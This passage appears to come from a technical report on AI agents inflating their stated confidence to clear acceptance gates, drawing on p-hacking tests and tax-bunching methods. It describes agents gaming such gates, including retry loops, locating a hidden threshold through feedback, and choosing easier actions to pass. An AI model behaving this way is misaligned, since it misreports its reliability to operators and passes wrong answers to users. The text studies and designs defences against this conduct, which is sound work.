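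The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack is more critical of the test. His website, Replicability Index, describes a simulation of fewer than 200 studies with high average power and no bias, in which the caliper test found bias every time. Schneck's narrow bands probably did better because only about 17% of the studies in his simulation had at least 80% power, so z-statistics rarely rose steeply through 1.96. Narrowing the bands reduces the effect of a slope but doesn't remove it. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) credits the test with needing few assumptions, but warns that a difference between the bands may reflect the shape of the distribution instead of selective reporting. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2024) left caliper tests out of their comparison in *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* for this reason.

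### Crowding and round numbers

Confidence reports are more like Schimmack's difficult case than Schneck's easier ones because they cluster near the top of the scale. In Dai and Wang's experiment, the middle 90% of each model's reports covered only about 7 to 12 points of the 100-point scale, and the most common value was 90, 95 or 100, depending on the model. A gate at 0.80 would be well below most of these reports, in a region where honest reports probably become more common as confidence rises.

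When a gate is near the top of the scale, such as a gate at 0.95 with bands 0.05 wide, the analyst has to decide whether the upper band includes 1.00. That decision could determine the result for a model like Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually gave its confidence as 100.

Heaping on round numbers is an even bigger problem for the test. Between 89% and 97% of each model's reports were multiples of five. Bands 0.03 wide around a threshold of 0.80 contain the values 77, 78 and 79 in the lower band and 80, 81 and 82 in the upper band. Only the upper band contains a multiple of five, so even an honest agent would produce a large surplus there. The same thing happens at 0.75, 0.90 and most other thresholds, because people also favor round numbers when they set them.

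Bands 0.05 wide contain one multiple of five each, 75 and 80. This removes the most obvious imbalance, but the test then mostly compares how often the agent reports 75 with how often it reports 80, and an honest agent needn't report them equally often. *Are most published research findings false?* notes that when caliper tests are applied to published research, wider bands can absorb inaccuracies from rounding but depend more on the shape of the distribution. Rounding a z-statistic to two decimals is minor compared with an agent's preference for multiples of five.

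Changing how the question is asked doesn't stop confidence reports from clustering on a few numbers. When Dai and Wang used irregular scales such as 0–73 and 14–86, 69–83% of reports were still multiples of five. Adding randomness to the model's choice of words helped only slightly, and GPT-5.2 still gave multiples of five 88% of the time at the highest setting they tried. Removing the bottom of the scale, so that it ran from 60 to 100, pushed reports even closer to the top and made them a worse guide to whether the models were right.

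### Allowing for heaps

One check is to repeat the test at round numbers where there is no gate. Suppose 96% of the reports in the two bands around a gate at 0.80 are above the threshold, and the shares at placebo cutoffs of 0.70 and 0.90 are 95% and 97%. Because the placebo cutoffs show about the same surplus, the surplus at 0.80 is no evidence that the gate had an effect.

Placebo cutoffs are only a rough guide because models don't report all round numbers equally often. If a model often reports 90 and rarely reports 70, the heaps at those two placebos will differ greatly in size, and nobody knows which is the better comparison for a gate at 80. Few round numbers are suitable as placebos, so it is also hard to judge how unusual the heap at the gate is.

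The operator could instead put the gate at an unusual value, such as 0.83. Few agents report 0.83 out of habit, so a cluster there would be hard to explain without the gate. If the agent's honest reports are all multiples of 0.05, this gate accepts the same ones as a gate at 0.85. But an agent trying to clear 0.83 may well report 0.85, so the upper band has to be wide enough to include it. Bands 0.05 wide would contain 0.80 below the gate and 0.85 above it, so the test would again compare two popular numbers.

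If an agent's confidence reports cluster at exactly 0.83, the agent may be trying to pass the threshold, or it may have just copied the number from its prompt, as some models copied a false count of errors in Yang's experiment. Either way, the cluster shows that the threshold affected the reports, and the operator can grade the answers to see whether they improved as well.

The most useful comparison is again with the same agent's reports when no gate applies. The analyst finds the share of ungated reports in the two bands that fall in the upper band, and uses it instead of one half in the binomial test. That share already reflects the usual slope in the distribution of the agent's reports and the agent's tendency to report round numbers, so the analyst doesn't have to model either.

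This share is itself an estimate, so the analyst has to allow for its uncertainty. In the earlier example, treating the honest share as known to be 55% gave a p-value of 0.18. If the 55% came from only 100 ungated reports, the p-value for the difference between the two samples would be about 0.24. Ungated reports are easy to obtain, so an operator can usually collect many more. The comparison still can't detect inflation that training has made habitual.

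### Testing for a jump

Density-discontinuity tests handle slopes differently. They estimate how common reports are at the threshold twice, once using the reports below it and once using those above, and compare the results. If the frequency of reports slopes steadily through the threshold, the two estimates match, whereas gaming should produce a jump between them.

Suppose an honest agent's reports become steadily more common between 0.77 and 0.83, with 125, 135 and 145 reports in the three steps of 0.01 below the 0.80 threshold and 155, 165 and 175 in the three above it. A caliper test compares the 405 reports below with the 495 above and gives a p-value of about 0.0015, which is a false alarm. A line through the three lower counts and a line through the three upper counts both reach 150 at the threshold, so a discontinuity test would correctly find no jump.

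The economist Justin McCrary introduced the best-known version in 2008 to check whether people manipulate a score that decides how they are treated, such as a test mark with a cut-off for a scholarship. His test sorts the scores into narrow bins, then fits a line to the bin counts on each side of the cut-off. A 2020 method by Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma estimates the density without binning the data. *Publication bias in the social sciences since 1959* applies a related approach to published results. It argues that even if the distribution of honest results has an unknown shape, it shouldn't jump at a nearly arbitrary threshold.

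For confidence reports, that last assumption fails because honest reports that heap at 0.80 also produce a jump. Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich (2021), in *Detecting p-hacking*, had the same problem with p-values that other researchers had extracted by computer from published papers, because many of the papers had rounded them to two decimals. They found a jump at 0.05 in four of six fields, using the method of Cattaneo and colleagues and a 10% significance level. They then tried to undo the rounding by adding a small random amount to each p-value, and the jump remained statistically significant only in biology. They warn that rounding leaves discontinuities even after this correction, so the test can't establish that p-hacking caused a jump.

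The correction suits confidence reports even less well. A p-value reported as 0.05 was rounded from a longer number, such as 0.0483, and the rounding rule limits how far that number could have been from 0.05. A model that reports 0.80 may never have computed a more exact estimate. Adding random amounts in both directions would also move about half of the reports of 0.80 below the gate, which would hide the evidence if the agent had raised them to exactly 0.80 to pass.

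### When gaming leaves no jump

Even without rounding, some forms of selection leave no visible trace. Faridani (2026) proves this for published test statistics in *When is p-hacking detectable?*. In his model, an honest test statistic is the true effect, measured in standard errors, plus normally distributed noise with variance 1. True effects can have any distribution, but the noise smooths it, so the distribution of honest results can't jump at the significance threshold.

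Suppose a researcher reports the first result if it is significant, but otherwise runs a second analysis and reports the larger of the two results. This rule treats results just above the threshold differently from those just below it, and Faridani shows that it always leaves a jump there. If the researcher instead always runs both analyses and reports the larger result, the threshold doesn't affect which result is reported, and there may be no jump to detect.

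A pipeline can follow either rule. Suppose an agent's reports vary independently from run to run, and half of them reach the gate at 0.80. Suppose also that 100 reports from single runs fall in a narrow band just below the gate and another 100 fall in a narrow band just above it.

| Rule | Just below the gate | Just above the gate | Tasks that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run once | 100 | 100 | 50% |
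| Run again only if the first report fails, and keep the higher | 100 | 150 | 75% |
| Always run twice and keep the higher | 100 | 100 | 75% |

Both rules for running twice raise the pass rate equally, but only the rule that reruns after a failure produces a surplus of reports just above the threshold. A caliper test could detect that surplus, but it would find nothing wrong with a pipeline that uses the other rule.

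No test based on published statistics can detect the second kind of selection. Suppose true effects are normally distributed around zero with a variance of 1, and each researcher reports the larger of two independent results for the same effect. Each published result is then the sum of a normal draw (the true effect) and the larger of two normal draws (the noise). An honest literature would produce the same distribution of results if its true effects were distributed like the larger of two normal draws and its noise were a single normal draw. A reader who assumed the literature was honest would think the average true effect was about 0.56 standard errors, when it is really zero.

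This depends on true effects being spread out. If every true effect is zero and researchers report the largest of eight independent results, the published results have a variance of 0.37. Honest results must have a variance of at least 1, so a test can detect the selection even though there is no jump. Elliott and colleagues had already found, using theory and simulations, that p-hacking aimed at a threshold is easier to detect than choosing the smallest p-value.

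Understating standard errors can be completely undetectable in two-sided tests. In an example from Faridani, researchers studying effects that are all zero report standard errors half as large as they should be. About 33% of results are significant instead of 5%, yet the distribution of results is identical to that of an honest literature with a wide range of real effects. Similarly, an agent that inflates all its reports without regard to the gate can send many more outputs through it without creating a jump in the distribution of reports there.

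### What carries over to confidence reports

Faridani's proof that threshold p-hacking always leaves a detectable jump does not apply to confidence reports. The proof relies on normally distributed noise, which rules out jumps in honest results. An agent's stated confidence has no such noise, so honest reports can jump at round numbers.

The warning about undetectable selection applies even more strongly to confidence reports. For test statistics, some distributions are impossible without selective reporting. Faridani uses this to build a test that measures how far published results are from the closest distribution that honest reporting could produce. Faridani found distortion in economics articles using each of four research methods, but none in 17,680 outcomes from large medical trials. Nobody could build the same test from confidence reports alone, because honest reporting could produce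 any distribution of them.

The difference between the two rules for running twice does carry over to confidence reports, provided that the operator knows how reports from single runs are distributed. In the example, retrying only after failure multiplies the number of reports just above the gate by 1.5, even if there is already a heap at 0.80. The operator could detect this increase by comparing the pipeline's accepted reports with those from single runs. An operator who has logged every attempt doesn't need a statistical test, since the log shows which tasks the pipeline ran twice and which report it kept.

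Small amounts of gaming are hard to detect in either setting. Faridani proves that when true effects cover a range of values, no valid test can reliably detect p-hacking if the share of researchers who do it is on the order of one over the square root of the number of results. For 10,000 results, that is around 1%. Detection fails because a slightly different set of true effects would explain the distribution almost as well. Similarly, a slightly easier mix of tasks could hide a small amount of overstated confidence in a pipeline.

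### How much data the test needs

A caliper test uses only the reports inside its two bands, so even a large dataset can leave very few to compare. Luskova, Buliskeria and colleagues (2026), in *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning*, reanalysed 291 estimates from 42 studies of how much pupils fell behind during the pandemic. They applied caliper tests at the threshold for a significant learning loss, a z-statistic of −1.96. With their standard width of 0.10 on each side, the bands contained only three estimates, one significant and two not.

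Three observations can't give a significant result at the 5% level, because even if all three were on the significant side, the p-value would be 0.125. At least five observations are necessary, and with exactly five, all must be on the same side.

Widening the bands to 0.50, five times the standard width, still gave only 18 estimates. At a width of 0.40, 11 of the 16 estimates were on the significant side, a result that was itself significant at the 10% level. Luskova and colleagues tried ten widths at each of three thresholds, so such a result is unsurprising even without p-hacking. They reasonably conclude that there is no robust evidence of bunching.

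The bands were nearly empty because most of the estimates were far from the threshold. The median sample was 50,000 pupils, and half of the z-statistics were at least 11 in absolute value. A caliper test on confidence reports can have the same problem if the gate is at 0.80 and the agent nearly always reports 0.95.

An operator can estimate how many reports to collect. If honest reports within the bands split evenly around the threshold and gaming raises the share above it to 60%, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 155 reports in the bands to have an 80% chance of detecting the gaming. If gaming raises the share only to 55%, the test needs about 620. When 1% of all reports fall in the bands, as in the learning-loss data, the operator must collect about 15,500 reports in total in the first case and 62,000 in the second.

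## Bunching estimates and moved thresholds

A caliper test can show that reports pile up just above a gate, but it doesn't estimate how many of them the agent moved there. Economists have a method for this, developed to measure how people respond to taxes. They compare the number of people near a tax threshold with the number who would probably be there if the threshold didn't exist.

### Kinks and notches

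In many tax systems, the rate on each additional dollar rises at certain incomes, which economists call kinks. A person who earns one dollar over a kink pays the higher rate only on that dollar, so they have only a mild reason to stop there. Saez (2010), in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a US subsidy for low-paid workers, but only among the self-employed. Employers report their workers' wages to the tax authority, whereas self-employed people report their own income, and a simple model of tax evasion could explain the result. An agent that states its own confidence is in much the same position as the self-employed.

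A notch is a point where the total payoff jumps. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied Pakistan's income tax, in which crossing a threshold raised the rate on a person's whole income. For the self-employed, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, adding about 7,500 rupees to the tax bill. Someone earning 305,000 rupees could have taken home more by earning less. Incomes clustered just below the notches and were sparser just above them. A 2008 reform effectively replaced the notches for wage earners with kinks. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and there was little or none at the new kinks.

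A confidence gate is a notch. If the threshold is 0.80, raising a report from 0.78 to 0.79 makes no difference, but raising it from 0.79 to 0.80 gets the output accepted. Unlike the Pakistani taxpayers, who gain by staying below a threshold, an agent gains by reaching it. Inflation should therefore produce excess mass (a surplus of reports) at or just above the threshold and missing mass (a deficit) just below it.

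### Estimating excess and missing mass

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Sort the reports into narrow bins and count them.
2. Choose a window around the threshold that is wide enough to include all the reports the threshold might have affected.
3. Fit a smooth curve, usually a polynomial, to the counts outside the window.
4. Use the curve to predict the counts inside the window.
5. Subtract the predicted counts from the observed ones.

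In practice, analysts combine the third and fourth steps in one regression:

count in bin j = β₀ + β₁xⱼ + β₂xⱼ² + … + βₚxⱼᵖ + (a separate adjustment for each bin in the window) + error,

where xⱼ is the confidence level of the bin. The adjustments fit the bins in the window exactly, so those bins have no influence on the curve. The prediction uses only the polynomial.

Here is an invented example for a gate at 0.80, with a window from 0.76 to 0.81.

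| Reported confidence | Predicted reports | Observed reports | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| 0.77 | 102 | 80 | −22 |
| 0.78 | 104 | 70 | −34 |
| 0.79 | 106 | 60 | −46 |
| 0.80 | 108 | 205 | +97 |
| 0.81 | 110 | 125 | +15 |

The missing mass and the excess mass are both 112 reports, which suggests that the agent moved 112 reports over the gate. That is about 27% of the 412 reports the curve predicted between 0.76 and 0.79.

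The number of reports missing below the gate may differ from the excess above it. If more are missing, the pipeline may have deleted blocked outputs from its log, or the agent may have raised some reports above the window, perhaps to 0.95. If the excess is larger, some of the extra reports probably came from below the window, for example because a retry loop replaced runs that had reported 0.60.

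Reports that remain just below the gate can also be used to estimate how many runs didn't respond to it. Nobody in Pakistan had a financial reason to earn slightly more than a notch, yet Kleven and Waseem found that 50–80% of the self-employed people they expected in that range were still there. They attribute this to frictions, such as not knowing the tax rules, and estimate that bunching would have been two to five times as large without them. Likewise, an agent that knows the gate, gains from passing it and can freely change its report has no reason to report 0.79. In the example, 60 of the expected 106 reports of 0.79 remain, so about 57% of runs didn't respond. If every run had responded, the excess mass could have been about 2.3 times as large. An operator might want to know this before switching to a model that follows its incentives more consistently.

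Heaping at round numbers complicates the estimate, as it does for caliper tests. Almost 60% of self-employed Pakistanis reported their income in even thousands, and the notches were also at round numbers. Kleven and Waseem measured the heaping at similar round numbers that had no notch and added it to the predicted curve. They couldn't do this reliably at low incomes, where the most obvious round numbers were all notches. Confidence scales have even fewer round numbers to compare.

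### Exam scores near a pass mark

The method works best when the analyst knows where people can manipulate a score. New York's Regents exams, for example, which students must pass to graduate from high school, are scored from 0 to 100, and for years the important cutoffs were 55 and 65. Teachers graded the exams at the students' own schools. According to Andrews (2016), a Stanford summary of the research, students who took the English exam were five times as likely to score 65 as 64, and those who took the history exam were 14 times as likely.

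Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, analysed about 1.6 million exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. State rules required teachers to rescore maths and science exams that first scored between 60 and 64, so the researchers started the window for the 65 cutoff at 60. They based its upper end on the grading scheme. In maths and science, a teacher could usually add enough points to reach exactly 65. In English, one more point on an essay typically raised the final score by four, so a 63 became a 67. The excess scores followed this pattern, with a spike at exactly 65 in maths and science and a wider bulge in English.

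Dee and colleagues fitted a sixth-degree polynomial to the scores outside the windows. They averaged the excess and missing masses, which were similar, and estimated that teachers had inflated 43.9% of the scores that would have fallen just short of a cutoff, or about 6% of all exams.

When teachers re-scored exams, the changes stopped at the first passing score they could reach. Fair corrections of honest grading mistakes would have lowered some scores and raised others past the cutoff by varying amounts. Maths and English tests for younger pupils in the city also had important cutoffs, but the state graded them centrally, and their scores showed no bunching.

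The strongest evidence came from rule changes. In May 2011, the state banned re-scoring. In 2012, some schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools graded the exams at central sites. For scores near the 65 cutoff, the table shows the estimated share that teachers inflated.

| June exams | Schools that joined the pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the changes | 73.2% | 62.4% |
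| 2011, after the ban on re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012, with central grading in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12.3% |

By June 2013, all the schools used central grading and the manipulation had disappeared. Newspapers had exposed the practice in February 2011, so publicity may account for part of the first drop, but it can't easily explain why inflation vanished in 2012 only in the pilot schools. The state didn't assign schools to the pilot at random, but Dee and colleagues found no major differences between the two groups.

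Dee and colleagues suggest that teachers inflated scores mostly to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. Inflation was already common before the city and federal governments began judging schools by their exam results. In an experiment that paid some schools for better results, those schools inflated 41.3% of scores near the cutoffs, while the unpaid schools inflated 44.2%. If an agent's reports bunched at a gate, that would similarly show that the threshold had affected them, but not that the agent was pursuing a reward.

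### What a single distribution can't reveal

An analyst who uses one set of reports has to guess what the honest reports inside the window would have looked like. The guess matters most for estimating how far the agent will exaggerate. Suppose there are 100 extra reports at 0.80. If an honest agent would have made 50 reports at each step of 0.01 below the gate, the agent could have produced them by raising reports of 0.78 and 0.79. If an honest agent would have made only 10 reports at each step, the agent must have raised reports from as low as 0.70.

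*On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2020) proves that estimates from tax data have this problem. Bunching at a threshold may be large because people respond strongly to the tax, or because many would have wanted an income near the threshold anyway. Unless the analyst makes assumptions about how preferences are distributed, incomes observed under a single tax schedule are consistent with any positive response. In one of the paper's examples, three different responses produce the same distribution of incomes, even though the largest is four times the smallest.

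Fitting a polynomial doesn't remove the problem, since it assumes that the hidden part of the distribution continues the visible part. Using US tax returns from the 1960s that Saez had analysed, Blomquist and colleagues tested how much this assumption matters. They estimated the elasticity, which is the percentage change in reported income when the share of each extra dollar that people keep rises by 1%. As they widened the window from $1,000 to $4,000 on each side of the kink, the polynomial estimate rose from 0.16 to 0.45. When they instead assumed only that the hidden distribution of preferences stayed between its heights at the two edges of the window, the elasticity could be anything from 0 to 1.5 with the widest window.

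Bunching can still show that people respond to some extent if the underlying distribution is smooth. This is enough to make the New York results convincing, because central grading produced smooth scores. Bunching is less helpful with confidence reports, which have spikes even without a gate.

Other economists think bunching estimates can be useful if analysts are open about their assumptions. Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert (2021), in *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching*, compared estimates under different assumptions for self-employed recipients of the Earned Income Tax Credit. The results were robust for unmarried taxpayers but not for married ones. Goff (2022), in *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, proposes reporting a range instead of a single number, and checking the assumed shape of the distribution against a reference distribution, such as incomes before a threshold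 was introduced or moved. About two-thirds of the 27 published bunching papers that Goff examined already made such a comparison.

A 2017 working-paper version by Blomquist and colleagues also offers a way around the objection. If people face different tax schedules but have the same distribution of preferences, the differences between their incomes can identify the response without any assumption about the distribution's shape. Tax researchers have to assume that preferences stay the same when the rules change, but a pipeline's operator can set up the equivalent condition.

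### Assigning thresholds at random

The operator would assign each task at random to one of two gates with different thresholds, tell the agent which threshold applies, and record its confidence before the gate acts. Random assignment gives both gates the same mix of easy and hard tasks, apart from chance differences. The agent's tendency to report round numbers also affects both groups, so the operator doesn't have to fit a curve or model the heaps at those numbers. Changing the threshold from one month to the next would be less reliable, because the model, the prompt or the tasks might change too.

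This is a proposal, and a limited literature search found no study that had done it with AI agents and measured their stated confidence. The closest was the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues described earlier, which gave models the same questions under thresholds from 0 to 100. The researchers measured whether the models answered, how often their answers were right and the probabilities they gave to the options. The models didn't state their confidence under each threshold, so the experiment can't show whether stated confidence changes with the threshold. The Confidence Game can't show this either, because Arghal and colleagues kept the user's threshold at 0.60. Kumaran and colleagues did find that models respond to thresholds to different degrees. For GPT-4o, a rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of 1.8 points in the threshold, compared with 0.66 points for Gemma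 3 27B. An operator would therefore have to run the proposed experiment on the model in use.

Suppose an operator assigns 1,000 tasks to a gate at 0.75 and another 1,000 to a gate at 0.85, then grades the answers with reported confidence from 0.85 to 0.90. The results might look like this:

| | Gate at 0.75 | Gate at 0.85 | Added by the higher gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from 0.85 to 0.90 | 180 | 300 | 120 |
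| Right answers among them | 158 | 228 | 70 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 76% | 58% |

The share of reports in this band rises from 18% to 30% when the gate moves to its lower edge. Accuracy in the band falls from 88% to 76%, so only about 58% of the added reports are right. Because the agent gave these answers a confidence of at least 0.85, it overstated its chance of being right by more than 25 percentage points on average.

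The calculation assumes that the original 180 reports would have stayed in the band under either gate. If the higher gate also led the agent to raise its reported confidence in some of its surer answers from 0.88 to 0.95, the band would have lost accurate reports, and the 58% figure would be too low. The operator can check whether reports above 0.90 are equally common in both groups.

### Telling inflation from extra work

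An agent that faced the higher gate might instead have checked more sources and corrected its answers. The band could also have grown to 300 reports that way, but about 88% of the added ones would have been right and accuracy in the band would have stayed the same. The operator can't distinguish this from inflation by counting reports and has to grade the answers.

Extra work and inflation can also occur together. Suppose further checking raised the accuracy of the 120 added answers from 45% to 58%. The agent would have done useful work, but not enough to justify the confidence it reported. The operator would get about 16 more correct answers per 1,000 tasks, although a change that small is hard to tell from chance.

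Accuracy needs to be compared between the two gates, not just with the stated confidence, because an agent can be equally overconfident under both. Mild inflation would again show up mainly in the counts, since it barely lowers accuracy.

Dee and colleagues also found that having a score inflated made a New York student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to complete the requirements for a more advanced diploma. They think some of these students would have learned the basics better if they had retaken the exam. Passing a threshold without the required knowledge can therefore cause problems later, as a wrong answer can when one agent passes it to another.

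### Sample, grading and blinding

Counting reports takes less data than comparing their accuracy. The operator needs about 200 tasks at each gate for an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 18% to 30% at the 5% significance level. Detecting the fall in accuracy takes about 700, because only answers in the band contribute. Detecting a rise from 18% to 21% would take about 2,700. Even with 1,000 tasks at each gate, the 95% interval for the accuracy of the added reports would run from about 42% to 74%. These figures assume the tasks are independent. Running every task under both gates, in separate sessions, would usually give more precise results for the same number of runs.

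The grades must come from something other than the agent's own judgement, such as hidden tests, later outcomes or human experts. Outputs with reported confidence from 0.85 to 0.90 clear both gates, so the operator can compare their accuracy under each gate even if blocked outputs are never graded. This makes the experiment possible for actions such as refunds, where a blocked proposal has no outcome. Measuring whether the agent did more useful work overall would require grades for the blocked outputs too.

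Human graders shouldn't see the agent's confidence or the threshold it faced, since a grader who sees a confidence of 0.88 may be more willing to accept a doubtful answer. The operator should also remove any mention of the threshold from the agent's written answer. The prompt has to state the threshold but shouldn't reveal that there is an experiment, since that may change the agent's behaviour. Each task needs a fresh session, or the agent may be exposed to both thresholds.

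If the pipeline retries blocked outputs, the operator should analyse first attempts separately. A higher threshold makes the pipeline discard more attempts, which changes the final reports even if the agent ignores the threshold. A third group of tasks could show whether the agent is just repeating a number from its prompt. The prompt for this group might mention that another team uses a threshold of 0.85, but explain that a person will review every output here. If reports between 0.85 and 0.90 were just as common in this group, the number itself would be the likely cause.

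As with a caliper test, the operator should fix the thresholds, the band and the number of tasks before seeing any results. It makes sense to choose two thresholds that would both be acceptable in normal operation, since the lower one will let more mistakes through.

### Distortion that moving the gate would miss

An agent that never learns the threshold can't adjust its reports to it, so its first-attempt reports would look the same under both gates, even if training had taught it to exaggerate.

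The experiment would also miss an agent that adds 0.10 to every report whenever there is a gate, whatever the threshold. Adding a group of tasks with no gate would reveal this. But if the agent exaggerates by the same amount without a gate, all the groups will look alike. Grading would then show that the agent is overconfident, but not whether training against a gate caused it. Dee and colleagues note a similar limitation in the New York study, where they can't separate leniency that changes smoothly across the cutoff from real differences in what students know.

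An agent may also report confidence far above the gate, as the model in the Confidence Game often did by reporting 1.0. If an agent responds to the higher gate by changing reports of 0.80 to 1.0, the band from 0.85 to 0.90 will look normal. The operator should therefore also compare the share and accuracy of reports at or above 0.85 under the two gates. Even this comparison will show no difference if the agent reports 1.0 under both.

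## Gate designs that discourage inflation

An agent has an incentive to inflate its confidence when the four conditions described earlier hold: it gains from acceptance, the gate depends on its report, it can freely change that report, and the penalty for accepted mistakes is too weak. Removing any one condition would remove the incentive. Most of the designs below only weaken one, and researchers have tested few of them on language models.

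### Auditing a random sample

An operator can strengthen the penalty by grading some outputs against the truth and scoring the reports attached to them. Under the Brier score, as derived earlier, an agent gains by raising its report to the gate if its belief is within √(B/w) of the threshold, where B is the bonus for passing and w is the weight on the score. If the operator grades only a random share a of the outputs, the agent expects only that share of the penalty, and the range widens to √(B/(aw)). To keep the range no wider than d, the weight must be at least B/(ad²). With B = 1, that gives:

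| Share of outputs audited | Weight for a range of 0.20 | Weight for a range of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 400 |
| 10% | 250 | 4,000 |
| 1% | 2,500 | 40,000 |

The audit has to include blocked outputs, because grading only the accepted ones creates the perverse incentives described earlier.

Penalties this heavy also give an agent that can choose its actions a reason to pick easy ones. Even an honest agent with probability q of success expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − q), which is largest when it is most unsure. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove that if some tasks are beyond an agent's reliable ability, it can't always take the most useful action, report its confidence honestly and pass the gate all at once. It can still report honestly and pass by substituting a safer action, such as fixing one line of a program when the user wanted a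 redesign. An operator who looked only at calibration and pass rates would think this agent was excellent.

The penalty also has to affect the agent. A deployed model learns nothing from an audit unless its developer uses the results in training. The operator can still withdraw an agent that fails its audits, but small exaggerations take a long time to detect. Suppose an agent reports 0.80 on answers that are right 70% of the time, and the operator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the problem. Detecting the exaggeration takes about 200 graded answers, or 2,000 outputs if the operator audits a tenth of them. Extreme reports are easier to catch, as Lovén and colleagues point out. If an agent reports 1.00 and is right 90% of the time, a single mistake disproves its claim of certainty, and 29 audits have a 95% chance of finding one.

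### Training for calibrated confidence

During training, the developer can leave acceptance out of the reward and reward accurate confidence, so that overstating certainty lowers the expected reward. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewarding Doubt* using the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule. A model that states a confidence of p receives log(p) if its answer is right and log(1 − p) if it is wrong. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the expected score falls from −0.67 for reporting 0.60 to −0.98 for 0.90 and −1.85 for 0.99.

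The model answered each question first, then rated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the training rewarded only the rating. This prevents the side effect of heavy penalties, since the model can't improve its score by choosing an easier answer. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, stayed at 63% for the main model, Llama 3 8B. The table compares each model before and after training on TriviaQA. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

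| Model and test questions | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.35, falling to 0.02 | 0.59, rising to 0.86 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, trivia | 0.53, falling to 0.15 | 0.60, rising to 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, trivia | 0.32, falling to 0.09 | 0.56, rising to 0.86 |
| Llama 3 8B, medical exams | 0.45, falling to 0.11 | 0.51, rising to 0.66 |
| Llama 3 8B, common sense | 0.28, then 0.29 | 0.54, rising to 0.64 |

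The rise in AUROC matters more than the fall in calibration error, because rescaling the confidence scores can't raise AUROC. The models evidently had information about their own reliability that their reports didn't reflect. But the improvement was much smaller on unfamiliar kinds of question, and an agent's work in a pipeline may differ from trivia more than a medical exam does. The largest of these models had nine billion parameters, and none of them had an incentive to overstate its confidence.

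That last point is the main weakness of the evidence. Lovén and colleagues show what happens when the same training also rewards passing a gate. Suppose a model believes its answer has a 0.75 chance of being right, and during training it tries reports of 0.70 and 0.80 equally often. Both are off by 0.05, so the Brier score penalises them equally, but only the report of 0.80 clears a gate at 0.80. Training therefore makes the higher report more likely. They prove that any positive bonus for passing pushes reports upward from the honest value, provided that the model's trial reports vary symmetrically around its belief and meet some technical conditions. A developer who adds a calibration reward but keeps rewarding completed tasks can therefore expect inflation to fall but not disappear.

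### Correcting reports from past data

An operator can correct the agent's confidence reports without changing the agent. If answers reported at 0.90 have been right 75% of the time, the gate treats the next 0.90 as 0.75. This weakens the link between the report and acceptance, and it works well for a model that is consistently overconfident. But an agent that adapts can respond by inflating its reports further, and the operator then has to update the correction again.

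The agent in the earlier example has beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it reports 0.80 for those between 0.60 and 0.80 so that they pass a gate at 0.80. Those answers are right 70% of the time, so the operator corrects 0.80 to 0.70 and the gate blocks them. The operator doesn't yet correct reports of 0.81, because past ones were honest, so the agent starts reporting 0.81 instead. The operator then corrects that too, and the agent moves to 0.82. This continues until the agent reports 0.90 for every belief between 0.70 and 0.90. Those answers are right 80% of the time on average, so the corrected report just passes. The correction is now accurate, but the operator can't tell answers with a 0.70 chance of being right from those with a 0.90 chance.

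No correction can recover that difference, and this kind of information loss caused most of the harm to trusting users in the Confidence Game. Correction works best for agents that don't learn from the gate's decisions.

### Raising the gate

A stricter threshold removes none of the four conditions, so agents will still inflate their confidence. It is meant to make that inflation harmless. McCloskey and Michaillat propose the same remedy for p-hacking in *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020). They suggest setting critical values, the cutoffs that a test statistic has to exceed, high enough to allow for p-hacking. The cutoffs also have to allow for researchers' response to them, because a stricter standard gives researchers a reason to try more analyses.

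Suppose there is no real effect, and a researcher who gets an insignificant result has an 80% chance of trying another independent analysis. With the usual z-statistic cutoff of 1.96, 21% of these researchers end up with a significant result. Raising the cutoff to about 2.56, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.01, brings the figure back to 5%, even though researchers run 4.8 analyses on average instead of 4.2.

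The stricter cutoff makes honest researchers more likely to miss real effects. A researcher who runs one test with 80% power under the old cutoff has only 59% power under the new one, and a false-positive rate of 1%, which is lower than anyone intended.

Raising a confidence gate to offset inflation can also encourage it. Suppose an operator wants every output with at least a 0.80 chance of being right, but expects agents to exaggerate by up to 0.10 to pass. The operator therefore follows Lovén and Tarkoma and raises the gate, in this case to 0.90. If the agents' actual beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an inflating agent gets the intended 20% of its outputs through, but an honest agent gets only 10% through. A developer who compared the two by pass rate would replace the honest agent.

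A single higher gate also fails if some tasks matter more to the agent than others. Lovén and colleagues note that the range of inflation varies with the stakes. In this example, if acceptance were worth four times as much on some tasks, the agent would exaggerate its confidence by up to 0.20 on them, and outputs with only a 0.70 chance of being right would pass.

### Hidden and random thresholds

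An operator can keep the threshold secret instead of raising it. The agent can still raise every confidence score it reports, but it can't aim for the threshold or copy it from the prompt.

An agent that learns whether each report passed can quickly find a hidden threshold. If the threshold is a multiple of 0.01, the agent can find it within seven reports by halving the remaining range each time. A retry loop provides this feedback if its error message says that confidence was too low. An agent with no memory between runs can't search this way, but training on the outcomes of thousands of runs could still teach a model the threshold. An operator can slow this learning by sending blocked outputs to a reviewer without telling the agent.

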